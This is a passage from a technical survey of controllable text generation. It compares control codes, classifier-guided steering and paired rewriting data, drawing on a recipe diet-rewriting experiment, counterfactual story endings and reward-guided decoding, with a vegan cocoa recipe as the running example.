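That finding may not carry over to a constraint whose parts depend on one another. You can usually tell whether a sentence is insulting by reading it alone, but in the cocoa recipe, the instruction to heat without boiling would be tagged "vegan" regardless of what was in the pot. Of the three tests, the Python one is closest to this kind of constraint, because a line's violations can depend on earlier lines. It was also the only test in which tagging scored worse than discarding whole documents with low average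 ratings. This result fits the concern but is weak evidence, since discarding text differs from labelling it in other ways too. A later section covers attempts to break a document-wide constraint into codes for each sentence.

Researchers have kept using labels in pretraining, though not always for steering. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) credits CTRL with the idea of a conditional language model and uses labels to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares several labels for that purpose. A model trained with web addresses did as well on nine tasks after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training.

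*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a warning tag. The developers inserted it at random positions in passages judged unsafe, until it made up 5% of the sequence, and never put it in safe text. During generation, the software compares several continuations and avoids those after which the model is likely to produce the tag. The model predicts the tag, so it is closer to an attribute classifier than to a code the user enters. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), the labels are lists of features that a passage has or lacks, and a separate network processes them and passes the result to the language model.

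| Work | Label | Text covered by one label |
|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Source of the text | A sequence of 256 or 512 tokens |
| Shi and colleagues | Classifier's score for each property | A short text, such as a sentence from a review |
| Korbak and colleagues | "Good" or "bad" | A sentence or a line of code |
| *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Web address | A document |
| *Safety Pretraining* | Warning tag | An unsafe passage |
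| *Steerable by Design* | Features present and absent | A segment of a document |

### A code means whatever its label marked

Training on labelled text makes the model imitate the texts that carried each label, including everything else those texts had in common. The result can be far from the label's ordinary meaning. All the training text for CTRL's "Diet" code, for example, came from r/keto, a forum about a low-carbohydrate diet that allows butter and cream. Someone who entered "Diet" to get a vegan recipe would be asking for text from the wrong community, and CTRL has no code for vegan food or for recipes.

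Keskar and colleagues offer a way to examine what a code has picked up. By Bayes' rule, the model can rank the codes for any given text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

For the sentence "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean", the three highest-ranked sources were forums about fitness, weight loss and the keto diet, which makes sense. But removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie" changed the ranking of sources. The associations behind a code evidently include punctuation as well as subject matter.

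LiFi's sentiment codes had a similar problem. They came from film reviews, while the prompts came from general web text. In three of the four examples that Shi and colleagues discuss, the model changed the sentiment by turning the text into a film review. When steered towards positive sentiment, it continued the opening "The worst of it all" with praise for a romantic comedy. An automatic sentiment classifier would count this as a success. A vegan code could also add other things common in vegan recipes, such as chickpeas or health advice.

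Comparing a code with its opposite, as GeDi does, removes some of these unwanted associations. If the texts under both codes are recipes, the model won't drift away from recipes. But chickpeas are more common in vegan recipes, so the comparison would still favor them.

The other remedy is to label more text. Shi and colleagues found that control kept improving as their classifier labeled more film reviews, up to the largest amount they tried. The label "vegan" would be easy to add, since a program can check a list of ingredients. But the label would then mean only that the list contains no animal products. Cocoa made with water would get the same label as cocoa made with coconut milk, and both would count as equally good examples in training.

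### Reading the property off the source

CTRL has no separate input for a source document. A model that does have one can partly predict the property specified by the code from the source, and rely less on the code. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues demonstrated this with news headlines in *FAST*. They fine-tuned BART to write a headline from an article and a code for "short" or "long", with the boundary at 55 characters. Ideally, the length of the headline would be independent of the article, so that $p(a \mid x) = p(a)$, where $x$ is the article and $a$ the length. In the training data, the two were weakly related. A classifier that read only the article guessed the length correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "long".

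This weak correlation had a large effect. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the code agreed with the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when the code contradicted it.

In a vegan rewrite, the code always conflicts with the source, because a recipe that is already vegan doesn't need converting. A source full of milk and cream also predicts the output's ingredients far more strongly than an article predicts the length of its headline. These studies did not measure the effect on recipes, but there is reason to expect it to be worse.

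Chai and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the model's own output:

1. Train a model with control codes in the usual way.
2. For every source text, have it write an output for each of the other codes.
3. Run a classifier on these outputs and discard those that don't match their code.
4. Add the rest to the training data and train again.

Each source then appears with several different outputs, and only the code determines which one is right. This raised the share of outputs that matched their code from 78.0% to 82.5% for headlines, from 76.5% to 87.1% for sentences in summaries of academic peer reviews, and from 68.1% to 80.5% for search advertisements. Without the filtering, the rates were 7 to 12 percentage points lower, which for headlines was worse than not using the method at all.

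Human judges who sorted the advertisements into categories found a smaller improvement, from 52.1% to 58.4% agreement with the code. The automatic figure was probably too high because the classifier that filtered the new training data also graded the results. When Chai and colleagues filtered with a weaker classifier and graded with the original one, the automatic score was 76.6%, still well above the starting point.

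The method also assumes that every code suits every source, and the paper acknowledges that this can fail. Some summaries of peer reviews have no author rebuttal to discuss, and a model forced to write about one may invent it. Similarly, some recipes are hard to make vegan, and it is less clear what should replace a roast leg of lamb than the milk in cocoa. If the filter checks only for animal products, it will also accept cocoa made with water, and the second round of training will reinforce that choice.

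*Steerable by Design* describes a different way to make a model depend on its labels. The developers spliced together pieces of training text so that the preceding words were less useful for predicting what came next. This should make the label more useful to the model, but splicing also breaks the continuity that a recipe rewrite depends on.

### Combinations missing from the training data

A collection may contain many vegan recipes and many cocoa recipes but none for vegan cocoa. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well steering methods handle such gaps. Their benchmark, CompMCTG, uses four collections of reviews, each labelled for two to four properties. They withheld some combinations of properties from training, then compared accuracy on those with accuracy on the combinations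 the model had seen.

They chose the withheld combinations in three ways. The easiest leaves out one combination at a time. A harder version leaves out half of them, selected where possible to maximize the difference between the two halves. The hardest keeps only enough combinations for each single property to appear in training. The table gives accuracy on seen and then on unseen combinations.

| Method | One left out | Half left out | Fewest kept |
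|---|---|---|---|
| Control codes (CTRL) | 78.9% → 75.1% | 77.8% → 70.0% | 77.9% → 65.9% |
| FUDGE | 59.4% → 42.1% | 57.2% → 41.5% | 58.0% → 40.9% |
| PPLM | 41.1% → 40.6% | 42.3% → 39.6% | 43.1% → 40.2% |
| ChatGPT, with five examples | 56.6% → 49.2% | 57.1% → 49.8% | 56.6% → 49.5% |

Control codes lost between 4 and 12 percentage points but still did much better than either classifier-steering method. PPLM barely dropped because it was already doing badly. The ChatGPT row comes from a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

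These figures give the share of properties that are correct, so a text with the right sentiment and the wrong tense scores 50%. This makes every method in the table look better than it would if only fully correct texts counted. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) reports that random guessing gets 42.5% in the collection with four properties (sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense). Control codes reached 68.3% there when one combination was missing. If errors in the four properties were independent, at most about 22% of the texts would have had all four right.

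Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model treats an unfamiliar combination of properties like the nearest familiar one. If its training data contains positive texts about sport only in the past tense, a request for the present tense may still produce the past. To counter this, they train the model to recombine properties. After an ordinary training step on one batch, they test the updated model on a second batch with the same properties in different combinations, then use the errors from both batches to adjust the model as it was before that step. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in 94% of the comparisons, but by at most 3.64 percentage points. The method can't be used in the hardest setting, where the training data has too few combinations to recombine.

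A better base model may help more. Bing and Shao trained a small network to turn the requested properties into a numerical code, and tested it on one withheld combination of properties from the four-property collection. Accuracy was 55% with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 76% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried to find a code by working backwards from a classifier, but this failed for reasons explained in a later section.

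The properties in CompMCTG are also easier to combine than a diet and a dish. Changing a restaurant review from past to present tense doesn't affect the kind of food it describes. But making cocoa vegan changes its main liquid, so a model that has learned "vegan" from salads and "cocoa" from dairy recipes still hasn't learned everything it needs to write a vegan cocoa recipe.

### A vegan tag has no pairs

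Suppose we avoid all of these problems by training a model in the same way as CTRL on a large collection of accurately tagged recipes, including plenty of vegan cocoas. Entering "vegan" and the title "Hot cocoa" should now produce a decent vegan cocoa. If most of the vegan cocoas in the collection use coconut milk, the model's recipe will usually use coconut milk rather than water. This is an advantage over the classifier in the previous section, whose score could not distinguish a good substitute from a poor one.

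The result is still just some vegan cocoa, but the cook wanted a vegan version of one particular recipe. In a collection of four equally common cocoas, two might be ordinary, a rich one with cream and a light one with skimmed milk, and two vegan, a rich one with coconut milk and a light one with oat milk. A good rewrite would turn the rich dairy cocoa into the coconut one and the light dairy cocoa into the oat one. But each training example contains only a tag and one recipe, so nothing in the data links a dairy recipe to a vegan one. A rule that turned the rich dairy cocoa into the oat one and the light dairy cocoa into the coconut one would fit the tagged data equally well.

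Let $s$ be the source recipe and $t$ the rewritten one. A model trained on the tagged collection learns $p(t \mid \text{vegan})$, but rewriting requires $p(t \mid s, \text{vegan})$. In the example, conditioning on the tag alone gives coconut and oat a probability of one half each, whichever cocoa the cook started with.

One could try to get round this by placing the source recipe in the prefix, after the vegan tag. But in the training data, part of a vegan recipe is followed by the rest of that recipe or the start of an unrelated one, never by a revised copy. The prefix would also put milk and cream under the vegan tag, a combination that never occurred in training. Hegel and colleagues tried CTRL on recipes, and the next section reports their results.

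A model trained on the wider web may still learn something about how to adapt a recipe, because cooks often publish a dish together with its vegan variation, which gives the model an unlabelled pair. A model with control codes might therefore be able to rewrite recipes, but that ability would have to come from something other than the codes.

### What paired data changes

Paired training data supplies the missing link. Each example consists of a source recipe, a code and the rewritten recipe, and the loss becomes

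$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{1:i-1}, s, c)$$

In the example with four cocoas, a model that doesn't use the source gives the correct milk a probability of one half, so its loss at that choice is always $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that uses the source can bring this loss close to zero. The tagged but unpaired recipes had no source, so training on them could not penalize a model for failing to use one.

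The training text for CTRL's "Translation" code placed each sentence next to its translation. In one example, Keskar and colleagues gave the model an English sentence about releasing a language model, and it produced a French sentence with the same meaning. English and French text labeled only by language would not have explicitly paired those sentences, however much of it there was.

The same sample also shows that the length of the paired texts matters. The translation data consisted of single lines in shuffled order, and the model translated the given sentence, then moved on to an unrelated one about the European Parliament. The model's bilingual text under the "Diet" code stayed on one subject from line to line, which Keskar and colleagues attribute to the longer posts in that part of the training data. For recipes, pairs of single steps could teach a model to replace "milk" with "coconut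 milk", but it would need pairs of whole recipes to learn that the replacement in one step affects the heating time two steps later.

Even whole-recipe pairs have to be varied. If every source had only a vegan rewrite, the code would carry no information, and the model could learn to make everything vegan regardless of the request. Chai and colleagues avoid this by giving each source several outputs. One cocoa recipe might appear with a vegan version, a low-sugar version and an unchanged copy. Someone still has to write those versions, or generate them with a model and check more than the ingredient list.

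## Testing both methods on whole documents

In the best-known test of whether PPLM and CTRL can change the content of a whole document, Hegel and colleagues had the two models write recipes for a requested diet. The recipes mostly fit the diet but had little in common with the original recipe. Neither model had received the original, which weakens the result as evidence against steering.

### A million recipes and seven diets

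Hegel and colleagues collected 1,254,931 English recipes, with a median of nine ingredients and nine steps. They considered seven diets: dairy-free, nut-free, egg-free, vegan, vegetarian, alcohol-free and fish-free. For each diet, they compiled a list of forbidden foods from Wikipedia and automatically tagged a recipe as fitting the diet if none of its ingredients matched the list.

The tags contain both false positives and false negatives. The program could tag "beefsteak tomato" as meat and "oyster crackers" as fish. It also missed foods that appear in a recipe's steps but not in its ingredient list.

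Recipes paired with their rewrites are hard to obtain in large numbers, so the researchers built approximate pairs. An alignment algorithm grouped the recipes by dish and matched those that broke a diet with those that fit it, which gave about 738,000 training pairs across the seven diets. The algorithm also scored how well individual steps corresponded, and the researchers kept the 9.8 million best step pairs for training.

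Different people usually wrote the two recipes in a pair, so the recipes can differ in much more than the diet. When the algorithm aligned two hot cocoa recipes, for example, the steps for filling the mugs matched almost perfectly, with a score of 99.9. The step for stirring in heavy cream and vanilla scored only 37 with its closest match, an instruction to add more chocolate syrup to a dry mix.

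### A rewriter that works step by step

Hegel and colleagues built their own system, the Contextual Rewriter, by fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on the step pairs. To rewrite a step, the model reads the source recipe's title and ingredients, the source steps up to and including that one, and the new steps it has already written. One tag specifies the source's attribute, such as non-vegan, and a second specifies the target attribute, such as vegan.

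The second tag works as a control code, though it isn't called one. The model that did best in this experiment therefore used control codes too, but its training data put each code next to a source and a target, while CTRL's recipe text had no such pairs.

In its first version, the model often drifted from the source. For example, it dropped the heavy cream and vanilla from the cocoa recipe without suggesting replacements. The researchers then added an ingredient prompt, which lists what the new step should contain. Either a rule-based program fills in the list by finding the ingredients in the source step and replacing forbidden ones using a published guide to vegan substitutions, or a second GPT-2 predicts them. The rule-based prompt gave the best overall results on the automatic measures, but training that version took 318 hours for each of two passes through the data, on as many as 64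 graphics processors.

### What each system had to work with

Hegel and colleagues compared their rewriter with many alternatives. Two of these generated no text. One was a rule-based program that replaced only the forbidden ingredients, and the other retrieved another recipe for the same dish with the right diet tag. Two more systems, Seq2seq Copy and a Transformer, rewrote each step in isolation.

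Others were reduced versions of the rewriter. The No-Context Rewriter reads only the title and the current step. The End-to-End Rewriter reads the whole source and writes the whole target at once. The No-Source Rewriter is a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the recipe collection, with no steering and no access to the source.

PPLM and CTRL worked the same way as the No-Source Rewriter. Each started from the title and ingredient list of a different recipe for the same dish, one that already fit the diet, and wrote one step at a time until it had as many steps as the source recipe.

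The table gives results for 1,000 test recipes. Adherence is the percentage of ingredients in the output that fit the diet. Closeness is ROUGE-L recall, the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both recipes, as a percentage of the source's length.

| System | Source text it received | Adherence, all diets | Adherence, vegan | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based substitution | Current step | 96.1% | 93.5% | 98.76 |
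| Retrieval | Used only to identify the dish | 93.4% | 84.9% | 28.40 |
| PPLM | None | 94.9% | 89.1% | 20.48 |
| CTRL | None | 94.3% | 90.1% | 24.69 |
| No-Source Rewriter | None | 96.4% | 91.1% | 20.35 |
| Seq2seq Copy | Current step | 99.0% | 99.3% | 25.98 |
| Transformer | Current step | 93.5% | 87.5% | 30.67 |
| End-to-End Rewriter | Everything | 97.0% | 91.8% | 25.60 |
| No-Context Rewriter | Title and current step | 99.9% | 99.8% | 31.81 |
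| Contextual Rewriter | Title, ingredients and steps so far | 99.6% | 98.5% | 31.16 |
| with predicted ingredients | The same | 99.6% | 98.9% | 28.93 |
| with rule-based ingredients | The same | 99.5% | 99.2% | 34.06 |

### Closeness to a recipe the model never received

PPLM and CTRL could not preserve the source recipe because they did not receive it as input. Any overlap between their recipes and the source came from the dish, the ingredients and the standard phrases of recipe writing. PPLM scored 20.48 for closeness to the source, almost exactly the same as the unsteered No-Source Rewriter. Even the human-written recipes that the retrieval system found for the same dish scored only 28.40.

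In one example, both methods rewrite a caramel popcorn recipe to be dairy-free. In four steps, the original recipe melts butter with syrup and sugar, adds condensed milk, cooks the caramel and pours it over the popcorn. PPLM's version combines margarine, sugar, syrup and salt, melts the mixture, boils it for five minutes and takes it off the heat. It never adds the popcorn because those instructions used up the four steps the software allowed, though PPLM might well have added it in a fifth. CTRL's version preheats an oven but never uses it, mixes cornstarch, coconut oil and peanuts, and also leaves out the popcorn.

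The closeness scores don't measure access to the source very precisely either. CTRL scored 24.69 with no access to the source, and the End-to-End Rewriter scored 25.60 with access to all of it. The Contextual Rewriter scored slightly lower than the No-Context version on both closeness and adherence. Hegel and colleagues write that the versions with context stayed closer, but their table shows this only for the version with rule-based ingredients. The automatic measures therefore don't show that context from the rest of the document helped, even though the task was meant to require it.

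### What the steering added

Comparing PPLM with the No-Source Rewriter comes closest to isolating the effect of steering, because both used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same recipes and started from the same kind of prompt. Adherence was slightly lower with steering (94.9%) than without it (96.4%). It was also lower with steering on a separate set of 1,000 development recipes (95.2% versus 97.6%).

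PPLM and the unsteered model can also produce very similar outputs. In one example, the task was to make a green bean recipe vegetarian, and the source recipe began by frying bacon. In place of that step, PPLM wrote to sauté mushrooms in butter until lightly browned, and the unsteered model wrote to sauté them in butter until soft. Both had started from the other recipe's vegetarian ingredient list, which contained no bacon, so a diet classifier had little left to improve.

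PPLM's word lists were also poorly suited to the task. For each diet, Hegel and colleagues listed the words that occur at least five times in recipes that fit the diet and never in recipes that break it. A word like "coconut", "tofu" or "oats" would drop off the vegan list as soon as a single recipe combined it with butter or eggs, which is almost certain in a collection this large. The remaining words are presumably rare ones, such as the brand names of vegan products.

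A list of this kind also can't directly lower the probability of "cream". It only raises the probability of words associated with vegan recipes. A classifier trained on recipe prefixes, as in FUDGE, might have done better, but Hegel and colleagues didn't try one. They also don't report the steering strength they used, even though PPLM's behavior depends heavily on it.

The test of CTRL shows even less about control codes. CTRL had no suitable diet code, so the researchers used "Links", its general code for web pages, and wrote the name of the diet in the prompt. The code indicated at most that the text came from the web. To test diet codes, researchers would have to train CTRL on recipes labelled by diet.

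The experiment shows that a word-list PPLM and an off-the-shelf CTRL, used as their designers demonstrated, are poor tools for rewriting a recipe. It doesn't test whether steering would still fail if the base model could read the source recipe. One could test this by adding an attribute classifier to the End-to-End Rewriter, which reads the source but still makes diet errors.

### Ingredients and whole recipes

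An adherence of 94.9% sounds high, but it counts ingredients rather than whole recipes. If each ingredient fits the diet with probability $p$, and errors occur independently, a recipe with $n$ ingredients has no violations with probability

$$P(\text{clean recipe}) = p^{\,n}$$

With nine ingredients, PPLM's 94.9% would leave about 62% of recipes clean, compared with 59% for CTRL, 72% for the No-Source Rewriter and 96% for the best model. For vegan recipes alone, PPLM's figure falls to about 35% and the best model's to 93%. The 4.6-point gap between PPLM and the best model thus grows to 34 points for all diets together and 58 points for vegan recipes.

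Errors probably aren't independent. A recipe that uses butter may well use milk too, and if violations cluster, more recipes are clean than the formula gives. With 94.9% of ingredients compliant and exactly nine ingredients per recipe, recipes average 0.46 violations. The share of clean recipes could then be anywhere from 54%, if no recipe had more than one violation, to about 95%, if the violations were concentrated in as few recipes as possible. Hegel and colleagues don't report the actual share.

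The average has other problems too. Every retrieved recipe was tagged as fitting the diet, yet only 93.4% of their ingredients passed the final check. Either the check wrongly flagged some ingredients, or the tags had missed forbidden foods. The second seems more likely, at least for meat and fish, because vegetarian versions written by experienced cooks scored 99.7% on the same measure. Many of the human-written recipes in the collection probably mention butter or stock in a step without listing it. A model trained on those recipes would learn to do the same, which may be why PPLM and the No-Source Rewriter sometimes broke a diet even though their ingredient lists fit it.

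High adherence can also come from text with little or no mention of food. For the bacon step in the green bean recipe, the No-Context Rewriter produced a street address in St. Louis, which can't lower the adherence score because it contains no animal products. Seq2seq Copy achieved 99.0% adherence with bland instructions such as heating oil in a large pot. It was by far the most repetitive system, with only 14.5% of its three-word sequences distinct, compared with 57.7% for PPLM.

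### Ten drafts and a filter

The best model's adherence may be partly due to a filter. Hegel and colleagues generated ten candidates and selected one using a set of rules. The first rule is that the step must contain no forbidden ingredient, and others concern length, punctuation and spelling. They say they did this for "our models" but don't specify whether that includes PPLM and CTRL.

Such a filter can give almost any system high adherence. If half of a model's drafts for a step contained a forbidden ingredient, and the ten drafts were independent, all ten would contain one only about once in a thousand times. If the No-Source Rewriter had the filter and PPLM did not, the filter could also explain PPLM's slightly lower score.

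It's unclear how strictly the filter worked, because the best model's adherence varied with the sampling settings. On the development recipes, adherence was 99.5% at the settings the researchers chose. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.9, which makes generation favor likely tokens slightly more, it fell to 94.0%. This was below the development scores of both PPLM (95.2%) and CTRL (94.6%). An effective filter should have prevented the drop. The best model's advantage over the steered models therefore depends partly on choices unrelated to how a model represents a diet.

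### Judges and cooks

Hegel and colleagues also asked people to rate rewrites of 150 recipes from 1 to 5, with five judges for each. They included only the five systems they describe as the best on the automatic measures, which left out PPLM and CTRL. The five included the retrieval system, although its adherence was lower than that of either PPLM or CTRL.

For overall quality, the Contextual Rewriter scored 4.60 without the ingredient prompt and 4.57 with the rule-based version of the prompt. The End-to-End Rewriter scored 4.52, rule-based substitution 4.47 and retrieval 3.91. Apart from retrieval, these scores are very close. The judges also agreed only slightly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.12 for these ratings and 0.14 when the judges chose between two rewrites of the same recipe. Ratings this inconsistent can't establish that the Contextual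 Rewriter was better than rule-based substitution, which only swaps ingredient names.

A comparison with skilled people is more informative, though small. Three experienced cooks who were or had been vegetarians rewrote 30 recipes from the test set. Their versions scored 99.7% for adherence and 77.08 for closeness, while the best model's versions of the same recipes scored 96.3% and 35.44. Judged by closeness, the model's output resembles another recipe for the same dish more than a careful edit.

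The green bean recipe shows how a cook's edit differs from a substitution. The original fries bacon in a skillet over medium-high heat for about ten minutes. A cook kept the skillet, replaced the bacon with garlic in olive oil, raised the heat to high and shortened the time to about three minutes. The rule-based program changed "bacon" to "imitation bacon" and left the ten-minute cooking time unchanged. The best model's version sautés mushrooms in butter for five minutes, which is reasonable cooking but keeps less of the original.

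The best model also made mistakes that the adherence and closeness measures don't capture. It sometimes changed the oven temperature halfway through a recipe, and it once wrote an instruction to dip cheese into bread. Hegel and colleagues call such mistakes uncommon.

### Stories with a changed beginning

There seem to be few other tests of whether steered models can change content across several sentences. The closest ones use a task from *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019). Each example gives a five-sentence story and a new second sentence that contradicts the original one. The model must rewrite the last three sentences to fit, changing as little as possible. For example, if Pierre dresses up for Halloween as a werewolf instead of a vampire, he no longer needs a black cape, but he still loves Halloween.

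This resembles the cocoa task because one change affects later text and everything else should stay the same. The pairs are much cleaner than the recipe pairs because people wrote each new ending by editing the old one. The training set has 16,752 rewritten endings. Qin and colleagues tested 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2, none of which used an attribute classifier or a control code. Human judges rated 100 outputs from each version on a three-point scale, and the table shows results for the medium-sized GPT-2.

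| Writer | Received the original ending | Keeps the plot | Respects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | No | 1.62 | 2.05 |
| Fine-tuned on stories | No | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| Trained to reproduce original endings | Yes | 2.60 | 1.66 |
| Trained on human rewrites | Yes | 2.62 | 1.82 |
| Human | Yes | 2.55 | 2.52 |

The models that received the original ending kept its plot but often failed to make the necessary changes. In one story, Rob trips over another player during a football match, apologizes and goes on to play the best game of his life. In the new second sentence, he learns the guitar instead. In the ending from the model trained on human rewrites, he trips over the guitar during a song, apologizes to the other person and plays the best song of his life. In the untrained model's ending, he goes on tour with a band, which fits the guitar but abandons the rest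 of the plot.

Training on pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a good rewrite. It rewards a model for using the source, but when most of the source stays the same, copying it is enough to get a low training loss. GPT-2 had learned to copy well but was poor at making the necessary changes.

These results also cast doubt on word overlap as a measure of rewriting. Across 800 endings, Qin and colleagues found that ROUGE-L overlap with human rewrites had a correlation of 0.75 with judgments of whether the plot was kept. Its correlation with judgments of whether the ending respected the change was −0.14. Girard and Piccardi (2026), in *DTO*, offer a partial remedy, which subtracts similarity to the original from similarity to a human rewrite:

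$$\Delta_M = M(\text{output}, \text{human rewrite}) - M(\text{output}, \text{original})$$

$M$ can be any measure of similarity. A model that copies the original gets a negative score if the human changed something. The recipe experiment couldn't use this score for its main comparison because the 1,000 test recipes had no human rewrites. Girard and Piccardi also train a model on scores of this type, which again requires paired data.

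Two later methods do steer GPT-2 on the story task without training it. *Back to the Future* (2020) presents DeLorean, which uses gradients much as PPLM does but applies them to the predictions for the whole ending. It works as follows:

1. GPT-2 continues the changed beginning, and the software stores its raw scores for every token position in the ending.
2. A backward pass adjusts these scores to make the original ending more probable.
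3. A forward pass recomputes the scores from the changed beginning and blends them with the adjusted ones.
4. The software repeats the two passes and draws a candidate ending each time. A separate model, BERT, then picks the most coherent candidate.

For position $n$, the blend is $\tilde y_n = \gamma\, \tilde y_n^{\text{forward}} + (1-\gamma)\, \tilde y_n^{\text{backward}}$, where $\gamma$ sets the balance between fitting the new beginning and keeping the old ending.

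The second method appears in *COLD Decoding*, by Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022). COLD gives each complete ending $y$ a probability based on several scores $f_i$ with weights $\lambda_i$:

$$p(y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(y)\Big)$$

For stories, the scores measure fluency, fit with the changed beginning, and overlap in word sequences with the original ending. The software starts from a draft and repeatedly adjusts every position in the draft along the gradient, adding random noise to explore different endings.

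Both methods reverse the roles that the base model and the outside score had in the PPLM recipe experiment. The base model's prompt already contains the changed beginning, so the base model supplies the change and the outside score pulls the text back towards the source. The table gives human ratings from the two studies. Scores can be compared only within a study, because the studies used different numbers of sentences and different judges.

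| Study and ending length | Method | Fits the changed beginning | Keeps the original ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Back to the Future*, three sentences | Unsteered, best of several drafts | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| *Back to the Future*, three sentences | DeLorean | 1.66 | 1.54 |
| *COLD Decoding*, one sentence | Unsteered | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| *COLD Decoding*, one sentence | DeLorean | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| *COLD Decoding*, one sentence | COLD | 2.12 | 1.82 |

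Steering made the endings more faithful to the original but somewhat less coherent. Steered models can thus keep part of a source when the source is part of the calculation, which supports the view that PPLM's low closeness on recipes was largely due to the set-up. DeLorean also avoided copying too much, unlike a GPT-2 trained to reconstruct original endings, which copied them word for word in 84% of cases and scored only 1.23 for fitting the changed beginning.

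COLD's experiments shortened the endings to one sentence to save computation, but each ending still took 33.6 seconds with the largest GPT-2. Only the DeLorean study tested a change running through several sentences. When judges compared its endings with human ones for coherence with the changed beginning, they preferred the human ending in 61% of cases and DeLorean's in 10%.

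## Scoring a document before it is finished

The recipe experiment left open whether PPLM would have done better with a base model that took the source recipe as input. Even with such a model, the attribute classifier would have had to score every new token while most of the recipe was still unwritten. This is harder with longer documents, because a classifier that works well on finished texts can give meaningless scores to unfinished ones, and errors too small to matter for one token can add up over thousands.

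### Scores trained on complete texts

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, analyzed the first problem for reward models, which score how good a text is. A reward model usually learns from pairs of complete texts in which a person has marked one as better. If $y^w$ is the preferred text and $y^l$ the other, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^w) - r(y^l)\big)$$

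where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Only the scores of complete texts appear in this loss. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can therefore minimize it and still give prefixes any scores at all.

In one example, the reward model scores every finished text correctly and every unfinished one as 0. Guided decoding adds a multiple of the score to each candidate token's log-probability. Until the last token, it adds 0 to every candidate, so the base model writes as it would without guidance. The score can affect only the final punctuation mark, and by then the cocoa recipe already contains milk and cream.

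The same argument applies to an attribute classifier trained only on complete texts. It may also explain why multiplying the base model's probabilities by such a classifier's scores failed in the PPLM experiments on sentiment. But the theorem describes what the training permits, and a real network will usually generalize to some extent from whole texts to their beginnings.

### Training on prefixes

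Rashid and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the one in FUDGE. They cut both texts in a pair to the same length, treat the beginning of the preferred text as the preferred beginning, and also train on these shortened pairs. They concede that people would find it hard to compare unfinished texts directly. With enough data, though, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a text starting with the first would be preferred to a text starting with the second.

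Steering with these trained scores is still only approximate. Rashid and colleagues show that the scores define a separate target distribution for each prefix length, and that the method chooses each token using the ratio between two of these distributions. Exact steering would derive every choice from one distribution over complete texts, which would require the same sum over continuations that is too large to compute.

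They tested the method on three tasks and graded the outputs with a separate reward model. The table gives average scores, with standard errors of up to about 0.3 for summaries, 0.2 for dialogue and 0.1 for UltraFeedback, a collection of varied prompts. "Base-model continuations" refers to the method of Mudgal and colleagues, which estimates the value function from texts completed by the base model.

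| Task and base model | Unsteered | Scorer trained on complete texts | Scorer trained on base-model continuations | Scorer trained on prefixes | Best of ten complete drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.32 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −1.08 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

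Scorers trained on complete texts improved the output in all three tasks, so their scores for prefixes were not arbitrary. Training on prefixes improved the output further, but the gain was large only for summaries. Learning to score unfinished texts was not enough by itself, since the method based on continuations did worst of the three steering methods.

Writing ten complete drafts and keeping the best one avoids having to score a prefix, and it did much better than any steering method on two of the tasks. The reward model's grades may be biased toward this method, because a reward model also chose the draft. But GPT-4, used as a judge, produced the same ranking. It chose the best of ten drafts over the prefix-trained method's text in 53% of dialogues and 52% of UltraFeedback responses, with ties in 11% and 19%. For summaries, it chose the prefix-trained method in 55% of cases.

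Steering took less computation than writing ten drafts, which always adds nine times the computation of writing one. The software scored ten candidate tokens at every step. This added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for Llama 2, because the scorer was about a twentieth of Llama 2's size.

### Average outcomes and best outcomes

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows another weakness of giving prefixes the labels of complete texts, which is that a prefix's score depends on how often the training data happens to continue it badly. For example, the data might contain four recipes, where the best one and two poor ones begin with "oat" and a mediocre one begins with "water". If the data compares the mediocre recipe with each of the others, "oat" wins only one comparison out of three. The scorer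 then learns to prefer "water", even though the best recipe begins with "oat".

They make a similar objection to the value function. In their example, the base model continues one prefix to a text with reward 6 half the time and to a text with reward −6 the other half, for an average of 0. It always continues another prefix to a text with reward 4. The value function therefore scores the second prefix higher, even though only the first can lead to the best text. They instead train a scorer to estimate the reward of the best possible continuation.

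Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal. Conditioning requires an average over the base model's continuations, because the same base model will write the rest. If a system can search for the best outcome, that outcome is a better guide than the average. Learning from the frequencies in someone else's data is harder to defend, since they may not match the base model's.

For a yes-or-no constraint, the best-outcome score gives very little guidance because it drops only when a token makes success impossible. Any recipe that doesn't yet contain an animal product could still end up vegan, so "water", "oat" and "In a medium pot" all score 1.

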